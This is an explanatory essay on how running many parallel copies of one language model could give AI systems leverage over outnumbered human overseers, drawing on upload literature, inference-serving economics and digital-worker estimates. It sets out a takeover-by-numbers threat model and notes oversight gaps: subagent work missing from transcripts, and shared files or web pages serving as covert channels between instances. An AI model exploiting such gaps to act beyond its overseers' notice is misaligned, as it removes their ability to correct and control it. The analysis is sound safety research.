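# Copying and parallel instances as a source of AI leverage over human overseers

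## One trained model, many running instances

A company that has trained an AI model can run many instances of it at once. With enough computers, the same model can help a student in one conversation, repair software in another and read contracts in ten thousand more. The people who supervise that work cannot be copied. Each has a limited working day, and adding another supervisor means hiring someone. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, worry about this asymmetry because instances of a model no smarter than its supervisors could still outnumber them by a hundred to one, or a million to one.

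### The parts of the arrangement

Suppose that an insurance company puts 1,000 instances of one language model to work on claims, under ten human supervisors.

All 1,000 instances use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. The weights do not change while the model runs. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in an April 2024 comment reproduced by the software developer Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file "from a frozen pristine copy" and runs the same software.

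An instance, or copy, is the model running one conversation or task. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. One of the insurer's instances has a claim for a burst pipe in its context and another has a claim for a stolen van, but they are otherwise identical. The model reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word claim file is roughly 4,000 tokens. Inference compute is the computing capacity used to run trained models rather than train them. It limits how many instances the insurer can run at once and how fast they write.

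Most of the insurer's instances are agents, which have tools and a goal and take many steps without a person prompting each one. A claims agent might open the file, check the policy, write to a garage for an invoice and authorise a payment. Agents can also start other agents. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 description of the character it wants Claude to have, provides for an instance that directs its own subagents. The ten supervisors may therefore be responsible for instances that no person started.

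Those supervisors are overseers, people or institutions responsible for noticing, stopping and correcting what an AI system does. The insurer's auditors, the model's developer and the insurance regulator are overseers too. Each supervisor has a hundred instances, too many to watch directly, so they work from transcripts, which record each instance's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. They also rely on a monitor, an automated system (often an AI model) that reads the agents' work and flags what looks wrong.

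### A new worker and a new instance

Suppose a storm doubles an insurer's claims, and the insurer wants another thousand handlers. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) notes that a human worker takes nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the job. On the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years. Even an experienced claims handler can pass their skills on to a beginner only slowly and in part.

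A new instance starts in seconds with every skill of the original. The developer pays for training once, however many instances follow. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point about minds in software, telling Gizmodo that once one of them has been taught the law, copying it can produce a billion competent lawyers.

The contrast needs two corrections. First, employers usually hire adults, so for one insurer the gap is between seconds and some weeks of recruitment. The twenty years matter only when a whole economy needs more workers than it has. Second, a new instance has the skills in the weights, but a good handler knows more than that. Whatever the first thousand instances learned about this insurer's customers and its awkward payment system is stored in their contexts and is lost with them, unless someone saves it to a file that new instances can read. Anthropic lists the possible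 lack of persistent memory among the ways Claude differs from a person.

Neither correction helps the supervisors much. To keep a ratio of a hundred to one after the storm, the insurer must find and train ten more people.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that copying changes the balance of power between minds predates language models, and its first detailed treatments were about human brains run as software. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that artificial intelligence might prove too hard to design, while scanning and modelling a brain piece by piece might be feasible. The result would be an "upload", a program that behaves like a particular person even though nobody understands how it works at any high level. Copies of an upload would need no childhood or professional training, so their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them.

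Hanson used the example of one such upload, a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy can earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own hardware. More copies follow while wages stay above that minimum. The copying stops when contract lawyers' wages have fallen close to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her. Hanson argued that a big family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could hurt it in creative trades, though a large number of standardised workers might be an advantage in a trade like contract law.

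Hanson also thought uploads were unlikely to take over by force under the right conditions. He pointed out that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely do. Short people do not rise up against tall ones, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they might be the next victims. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised integrating uploads as fully as possible and warned against treating them as property. A footnote extends the advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

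Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how copies could come to act as a unit. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at the best moment of the day, start a copy from that state whenever a short job comes up, and delete the copy once the job is done. No worker would ever be tired or bored, and Shulman guessed that output on tasks of under an hour might rise severalfold.

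The same technique has a political consequence. A saved state's loyalties are fixed, so its owner can test them at length before making any copies, and replacing the copies often gives their loyalties no time to drift. Billions of copies could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force of uniform outlook, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Shulman thought this could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and suggested that rival powers might use joint teams of copies to inspect each other's compliance with treaties. Copied overseers were therefore part of the idea almost from the start. The abstract of a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, makes the argument about intelligent software in general.

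Sotala widened the subject to all digital minds, designed or uploaded, and treated copying as one of several co-operative advantages, along with better communication, the transfer of skills and what he called perfect co-operation. Large groups of people find it hard to pursue even a shared goal, because each member gains by leaving the effort to others. Minds built without self-interest would not have that problem. Sotala noted that copying requires hardware to run the copies, and that most of the other advantages require minds that are easy to modify. In one rough calculation, a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many computers as the best malware of the day and each computer was a hundred times more powerful than a 2012 personal computer.

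Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these points to many more readers. In a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, Bostrom described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the disagreements over goals found in human organisations. He added that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their memories by pooling their databases at intervals, so that each had access to what any of them had learned in the past hour. He noted that first-generation brain emulations could not do this because they would lack a standard format for exchanging memories. The book also gave the name "collective superintelligence" to a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.

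Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the 1994 scenario at book length ("em" is short for emulation). Its most useful addition here is the "spur", a copy that is created at the start of a working day and ends or retires by its close. Spurs perform most of the labor in Hanson's em economy, many of them on tasks that take an hour of their own time. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost. Managers in that world are also ems, and unlike the insurer's ten supervisors, they can run fast enough to oversee more subordinates than a human manager could.

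### From copied brains to language models

Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that brain emulations will arrive before other forms of AI are halfway to human ability. Instead, language models came first, and no one has emulated a human brain.

Much still carries over. Developers train a model once and copy it at will, and the number of instances depends on hardware. An instance that is started for one task and closed afterwards is much like a spur, and the frozen weights serve as Shulman's saved state, since every new instance starts from the same point no matter how long earlier ones worked. Testing also carries over, because a developer who examines the weights before release is examining what every instance will run on. But the tests cover only the situations that testers thought to try, and a thousand agents at work will meet others. Hanson's worry about sameness of thought applies at least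 as strongly.

An AI instance earns no wages, takes out no loans and never retires, so the competition that pushed Hanson's lawyers towards subsistence has no direct counterpart, and neither does the evolution of values that he derived from it. Companies instead shape a model's values in training and choose which model to run. Shulman needed a long argument to show why emulated people would accept deletion, but the insurer closes an instance when the claim is settled, whatever the instance might prefer.

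The larger difference between uploads and language models is that an upload would have the friendships, fears and loyalties of a known person. Hanson's reasons for expecting peace depend on those human motives. Anthropic describes Claude as a new kind of entity and says it is not "a digital human". Hanson's reassurance is therefore weaker for language models, but that doesn't mean we should expect conflict.

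Shared weights also do not guarantee a shared goal, though the phrase "copy clan" suggests one. Each instance takes instructions from whoever set it to work. The same Anthropic document considers a case in which Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, which may be another instance of Claude. Whether two copies would remain opponents if they had a reason to cooperate is an empirical question about how models behave, and the texts on emulation cannot settle it.

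In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the idea for today's type of model. Part of his definition of "powerful AI" is that the computers used to train a model could then run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together as people collaborate. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that he still expected computing clusters of the necessary size by about 2027.

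Amodei's geniuses are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so it is unclear how much of their power comes from their number. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems of merely human ability could prevail through their numbers. He returned to the point in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), where Wiblin remarked that people had seldom made this argument and that superintelligence had dominated the discussion.

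### The chain of claims

Set out in order, the argument from numbers has five steps:

1. Copies are cheap. Once a model exists, another instance costs only the computing it uses.
2. They add up to a large workforce. This depends on how much inference compute there is and how much of it one instance needs, and an instance counts as a worker only on tasks it can do.
3. They can act together. A thousand agents that duplicate each other's work, or get in each other's way, are worth far less than a thousand agents that divide a job between them.
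4. People cannot watch them all. The insurer's supervisors can read some transcripts and must trust a monitor, or luck, for the rest.
5. So numbers alone can give leverage, the ability of a group of AI instances to affect outcomes in ways their overseers cannot notice, refuse or reverse in time. The word describes an ability, and a group of instances could have it without any plan to use it.

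## How one set of weights serves thousands of instances

The claim that copies are cheap depends on how a server runs a language model. A company loads the weights once onto a group of linked chips, and every conversation on those chips uses them, so an extra instance needs only its own working memory and computing time.

### Reading the input and writing the reply

Suppose that one of the insurer's agents receives 8,000 tokens of instructions, policy wording and claim documents, and writes a 1,000-token assessment.

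The server begins with prefill, in which the model processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. For every token, each attention layer (a part of the model that relates a token to the text before it) computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model later compares new tokens with the keys to find relevant earlier text, and takes the content from the values. The server saves both in the KV cache, the working memory of one conversation, so that the model does not have to recompute them.

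Decoding then produces the reply one token at a time. At each step, the model runs the newest token through the weights, reads the cache and outputs the next token, and the cache grows by one entry. The assessment takes 1,000 steps, which must run in sequence because each token depends on the ones before it.

An agent goes through this cycle many times. For example, it writes to a garage for an invoice and carries on when it arrives. If the server has kept the cache, only the invoice needs prefill, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains. This can save a lot of computation. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for one day in February 2025, when its models received 608 billion input tokens and the servers already had 56% of them cached.

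### One read of the weights for a whole batch

A chip stores the weights in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before it can use them. During prefill, it processes thousands of input tokens at once each time it moves the weights. But when it decodes a single conversation, it has to move the weights again for every token, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

Servers decode many conversations together as a batch. At each step, the chip fetches the weights once and applies them to the newest token of every conversation. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with a single warehouse trip. The chip must still read a separate KV cache for each conversation, so batching does not reduce those reads. *FlashAccel* (2026) also distinguishes the weights, which all requests share, from the KV cache, which belongs to one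 request.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from April 2026, the chief executive of the chip company MatX said that serving users one by one can cost a thousand times more than serving them in batches. Pope also derived the batch size at which the gain runs out. Fetching the weights takes a time equal to the model's total parameters (its individual weights) divided by memory speed. The arithmetic takes the batch size times the parameters active for each token, divided by computing speed. Setting the two equal gives

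batch size ≈ 300 × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

where 300 is roughly the ratio of computing speed to memory speed on current chips. The second factor matters because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If that fraction is one eighth, the formula gives 2,400 conversations.

Pope compared the batch schedule to trains. A new batch departs about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, and a request that just misses one waits for the next. Starting another instance on a running server means little more than adding a new text to the next batch.

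LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, measured the effect on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With a single conversation, the chips together produced about 113 tokens per second before further optimisation. In a set-up designed for many conversations, each chip handled 2,808 tokens per second.

### One rack, worked through

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates how many instances of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, can run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips.

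At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 GB of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory. The rack can move 576 TB per second, so one fetch of the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The cache of an 8,000-token conversation takes up roughly 0.28 GB and adds 0.0005 milliseconds. For a batch of B conversations, the data movement in each decoding step therefore takes about

0.87 + 0.0005 × B milliseconds

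A step takes 0.92 milliseconds with 100 conversations and 1.3 milliseconds with 870. With 870, the rack produces almost nine times as many tokens in a step that lasts about 40% longer.

The arithmetic grows in proportion to the batch size. Reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000 takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's full computing power for each conversation, or 0.0015 milliseconds per decoding step. The rack can do this work while it moves data, so the arithmetic adds no time until the batch reaches about 870 conversations. Beyond that point, a larger batch doesn't increase total output, so each conversation runs more slowly.

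On ideal hardware that total would be over 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs to account for delays between chips and other inefficiencies, which lowered the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, the rack could serve about 11,400 instances.

The instances' caches take 0.28 GB each, or 3.2 TB in total, so caches and weights together fill 3.7 TB of the 13.4 TB of memory. If every instance needed its own copy of the weights, the same memory would hold 26 instances.

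On these figures, the insurer's thousand agents would use less than a tenth of one rack, so the second thousand it wanted after the storm would fit in the same rack.

Measured results are lower. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, recorded about 1,200 simultaneous conversations at 64 tokens per second each for Kimi K2 models on this type of rack, or about 77,000 output tokens per second. That total would support 2,200 instances at 35 tokens per second each, even if slower service did not increase it. DeepSeek's production servers used older chips, and each eight-chip server produced 14,800 output tokens per second at 20 to 22 per conversation, or around 700 conversations. The same density would put 6,300 on a 72-chip rack, although DeepSeek's conversations were shorter and slower than Epoch AI's, and other servers handled the prefill. A range of two thousand to eleven thousand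 short conversations per rack seems reasonable.

### Longer conversations

Agents often work with far more than 8,000 tokens, and the number of instances falls steeply as contexts grow. During prefill, the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for this step grows with the square of the context length. At 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of 130, down from 870. The table applies the decline Epoch AI estimated across all such racks to the single rack above.

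| Context (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Cache per instance | All caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 11,400 | 0.28 GB | 3.2 TB |
| 25,000 | 120,000 | 3,400 | 0.9 GB | 3.0 TB |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 290 | 4.5 GB | 1.3 TB |

The figure in the last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the model processes all 128,000 tokens again for every 1,000 it generates, but if an agent's cache is still in memory, the model processes only the new tokens. Memory then limits how many agents the rack can serve, and it has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 GB each. An agent waiting for a reply from a garage also takes up memory, unless the server evicts its cache and restores or rebuilds it later.

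Developers have also made the cache much smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) needs about 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 KB. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* gives about 5 KB for DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026). At the same context length, an extra instance of DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore needs about a hundredth of the cache memory that an extra instance of Llama 3.1 405B needs.

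### More copies or faster copies

The same chips can also run fewer instances, each at a higher speed. A smaller batch has fewer caches to read at each step, and when a model is spread over more chips, they can fetch its weights in parallel.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) worked out both extremes for a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips. The figures are forecasts from April 2025 for chips that Dean expected a leading AI company to have in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and can move 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB.

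To run the most copies, the company loads the whole model onto every chip. That leaves about 11 TB per chip for caches, enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens, or 440,000 copies across the cluster. Each step moves 16 TB of weights and caches, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

To get the most speed, the company spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens per second, and the cluster runs 1,000 copies. Dean thought spreading the weights over many more chips would fail, because the chips would spend their time communicating with each other.

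At the slow end, the cluster's total output is 440,000 × 45, or 19.8 million tokens per second. At the fast end, it is 1,000 × 1,350, or 1.35 million. Choosing speed makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output about fifteenfold, because each fetch of the weights serves only ten copies at the fast end, compared with 440 at the slow end.

Dean's caches, at 25 GB per copy, look large now. Kimi K2.6 would need about 0.7 GB for a context of the same length, though it is a tenth the size. With caches that small, memory would no longer limit the cluster to 440,000 copies, and arithmetic speed would probably set the limit instead.

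Measurements on real hardware show the same kind of trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports August 2026 results for a programming workload. Each chip handled a total of 6,234 tokens per second at 30 tokens per second per user, but only 1,247 at 150 per user. Making output five times faster for each user therefore reduced total throughput by four fifths, and each chip served about one twenty-fifth as many users. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the best available trade-off between speed and cost per token for several models, accounting for network limits as well as memory and arithmetic.

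Customers can already pay more for faster output from the same model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the output speed, and OpenAI charges double for fast mode on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to the guide site claudefa.st, Anthropic's price for fast mode fell from six times the standard rate in February 2026 to twice the standard rate in May.

The choice also affects human overseers, who would have fifteen times as much text to review at the slow end of Dean's range as at the fast end. At the fast end, though, an agent could finish a long task before anyone had opened its transcript.

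### Branches, subagents and new weights

Branching lets a new instance start with what an earlier one has learned. Anyone who has the earlier instance's context can copy it mid-task. If an agent has spent 100,000 tokens working out how the insurer's payment system behaves, the insurer can start fifty branches from that point, each with everything the original had read and tried.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running programming agents, offers this as a "fork". According to the developer blog mejba.me, a fork inherits the whole conversation and shares its stored cache, so the user does not pay full price for the same tokens again. After the split, each branch builds up its own context, which is not automatically shared with the others.

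An agent can also start subagents, each with an empty context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance that takes a task, does the work and returns only the result. Anthropic's documentation says each can have its own instructions, tools and permissions. One of the insurer's agents could give twenty subagents one medical report each and get back twenty summaries. The agent's own transcript would contain the summaries but not the reading behind them, so a supervisor who opened only that transcript would miss most of the work.

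Replacing the weights changes every instance that runs on them. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint-engine* can update the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports a method that cut the transfer time for the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2, but uses extra memory on the training machines. Engineers built both tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers repeatedly update the weights. A company could send out a correction the same way, which no employer can do with ten thousand trained staff. These times cover only the transfer, though, and finding a fault and training it out of the model can take far longer. A new fault would also spread as fast as a correction.

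### What the instances do not share

Two of the insurer's agents can run in the same batch on the same chips, but neither can see the other's claim. If one discovers that a garage is sending false invoices, the other 999 will keep paying that garage until someone tells them.

Information passes between instances only through a channel, such as a parent agent that collects results or a file that several agents can read. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions that need to communicate use a separate feature called agent teams. Agents with tools may also have channels that nobody set up for communication, because any folder or web page that two of them can edit can carry messages.

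## How many workers the computing power amounts to

An AI instance that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. That could match the daily output of a dozen people or less than half that of one person, depending on how many tokens equal a day of human work. A thousand agents could therefore do the work of about 12,000 claims handlers or of fewer than 500.

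Every estimate of headcount has the same basic form:

number of workers = computing capacity ÷ capacity needed to do one person's work

Researchers have measured capacity in arithmetic operations, tokens and finished tasks. Their estimates for OpenAI range from about 100,000 to 80 million digital-worker equivalents. This unit is the number of people it would take to match the AI's output on tasks the AI can do.

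### Running copies on the training chips

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and when training ends the developer still has the chips. Karnofsky used this in 2022 to estimate, on his blog Cold Takes, how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run:

copies × running time = computation used in training ÷ computation per second for one copy

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of a future AI partly from those of the human brain. In his scenario, a company trains an AI around 2036 that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. At about 3.2 × 10⁷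 seconds per year, that is enough to run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. The 300 million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he put at 5 billion.

The number of copies the company could run at once depends on how long the training took, because shorter training requires more chips. The company could run 300 million copies if training took a year, or 1.2 billion if it took 100 days.

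The result is very sensitive to two guesses about a hypothetical machine. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times as much computation as Cotra's central estimate of what a developer could afford in 2036. Using Cotra's central estimates for both would give 3 million copies for a year, assuming that the smaller training run was enough to produce the machine. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his own figures do, because they imply a later date and a bigger training run.

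He also assumed that chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train it. They usually do less, because generating output leaves their arithmetic units partly idle. Dean assumes that a leading company's chips reach 40% of their peak speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. At 10%, the estimate of 300 million copies would fall to about 80 million.

### Tokens compared with human thought

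In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla started from a model already in use, OpenAI's GPT-5, and estimated its daily output in two ways.

The first estimate, based on hardware, assumes that OpenAI has inference chips equivalent to 480,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. At full speed these would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day, and at a realistic rate of use about 10²⁵. The estimate also relies on a guess that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter requires two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

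The other approach starts from the number of messages. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the model through their own software might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

For the human side, Denain and colleagues used the speed of thought, because people think far more words than they write or speak. At 380 words per minute, a person gets through 182,400 words in eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens. So:

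19 trillion tokens ÷ 240,000 tokens per worker ≈ 80 million workers

Epoch AI checks the 19 trillion figure against Google's total of 980 trillion tokens processed in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day. This check is weak because, as Epoch AI notes in later work on inference capacity, Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write.

The larger problem is that the division treats one GPT-5 token as worth one token of human thought. This makes the estimate too low for translation, where the model needs far fewer tokens than a person would think through, and too high for programming.

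### Tokens per finished task

An alternative is to count how many tokens the model uses to get a piece of work done. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has a set of software tasks and knows how long each takes a person. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens:

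19 trillion tokens ÷ 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers

A person thinks at a rate of roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would on these tasks. This accounts for the whole difference from 80 million.

I would trust this method most for programming, because all the tasks are software tasks. The formula also leaves out failed attempts and the time someone spends setting the task and checking the result. And a day's work is rarely eight separate one-hour tasks. For example, a claims handler who spends a day on one disputed fire claim has to remember in the afternoon what the surveyor said that morning.

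Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of the order of magnitude.

### Chips compared with brains

Before anyone had token counts to work with, researchers often divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of a brain:

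workers = FLOP per second available ÷ FLOP per second of a human brain

For comparison, Epoch AI also converts computing power into a number of human brains, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, enough for 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of the headcount, but its figures give a gap of 60 to 70 times. A gap of 500 times would imply a headcount of about 50 million, and the article's abstract does give a figure of tens of millions.

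Working hours explain part of the remaining gap. The token methods compare a machine that runs 24 hours a day with a person who works eight, while the brain method compares the two second by second. Running nonstop, 116,000 brains would do the work of about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which narrows the gap to about twentyfold.

The rest comes from the computation used per token. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about eight tokens per second, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use over 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, between 200 and 1,200 times as much as GPT-5. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would multiply the number of workers by ten. A brain also sees, moves a body and learns all day, which an AI claims agent does not do. The brain method would suit an AI that needed as much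 computation as a person. Today's models do some human work with much less, and cannot do other human work however much computation they use.

### Capacity around the world

These estimates cover one company in 2025. The best starting point for a worldwide estimate is Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation of inference capacity. It gives the total output if Kimi K2.6, the model from the rack example, ran on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks. Dividing that output by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances that could run at once.

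The last two columns of the table convert the output of a full day into workers, with the token figures from the OpenAI estimate.

| Context (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous instances | Workers, by tokens of thought | Workers, by tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 7.2 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 2.2 billion | 65 to 650 million |
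| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 180 million | 5 to 54 million |

The tokens-per-task figures come from GPT-5, but using them for Kimi K2.6 seems reasonable because the two models have similar scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

The bottom row is the most relevant to agents, because agents tend to have long contexts. The 570 million figure is better read as a count of short conversations than as a count of workers. The 14 million figure is probably too low, for the same reason as the long-context figure for a single rack.

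Changing other assumptions would raise or lower the estimate. The GB200 and GB300 made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time. If the remaining chips served models equally well, the long-context figure would rise to 36 million, but many of them are older and would do worse. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs a language model, but companies use some chips to train new models and to choose which advertisements people see, which would lower the figure. The best models are also more expensive to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot charges close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, and the same chips would run about 4 million long-context instances.

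Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. In May 2026, it estimated that inference capacity was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year for a fixed model size and context length. At that rate, the 14 million long-context instances of late 2025 would become 49 million by late 2026, and the 570 million short-context ones would become 1.9 billion.

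Newer figures suggest that agents have gained more than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a finding that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The finding uses a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more than arithmetic for long contexts. Growth of 4.6 times would raise the 14 million to about 66 million.

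### Who uses the chips

Nobody could use all of this computing power to run copies of one model, because many companies use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The shares in the last column assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

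| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

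Together the five developers used about 38% of the world's AI computing power. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and the world total of 16 million is based on an assumed three-month delay between a chip's sale and its operation. If the delay is six months, the total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

The OpenAI row is fairly reliable, since the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres draw. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. The Google and Meta rows are uncertain because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI labs and everything else. The table probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them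 might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

With everything else unchanged, these figures raise the estimate from 7 million workers to 13 million. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference. At that share, inference had 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, compared with the 480,000 that Denain and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, as it had in each of the two years before, which would mean roughly 50 million workers by the end of 2026. This projection is shaky because OpenAI's newer models may use more computation per token than GPT-5, or fewer tokens per task.

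A company can also move chips from one use to another in days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. If OpenAI stopped training and ran copies on every chip, its headcount would roughly double.

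### Forecasts for 2027

Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario concerns a narrower group, the copies that do research inside the leading AI company. Dean expected the company to run 300,000 of them in early 2027, each at 230 tokens per second, and 600,000 by the end of the year at 430 tokens per second. (Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.)

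Because the copies are fast, they amount to many more workers than their number suggests. The early 2027 group would write 69 million tokens per second, or as much in a day as 25 million people think in a working day. By the end of the year, the equivalent would be 93 million people. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power. Dean did not expect this share to rise further, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and running more copies would leave too little computing power for those. By late 2027, experiments would take 35%.

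The hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean predicted in April 2025 that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold. The predicted numbers of copies are much less certain because they depend on a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and then improves very fast.

Dean's figures also allow a check on Karnofsky's method. The largest training run of early 2027 would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and produce a model with 10 trillion active parameters, which uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. The same amount of computation could generate 10¹⁵ tokens, equivalent to the thinking of 11 million people working eight hours a day for a year. The model needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce the equivalent of one second of human thought, close to Karnofsky's 10¹⁴. His total is much larger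 mainly because he assumed a training run fifty times the size.

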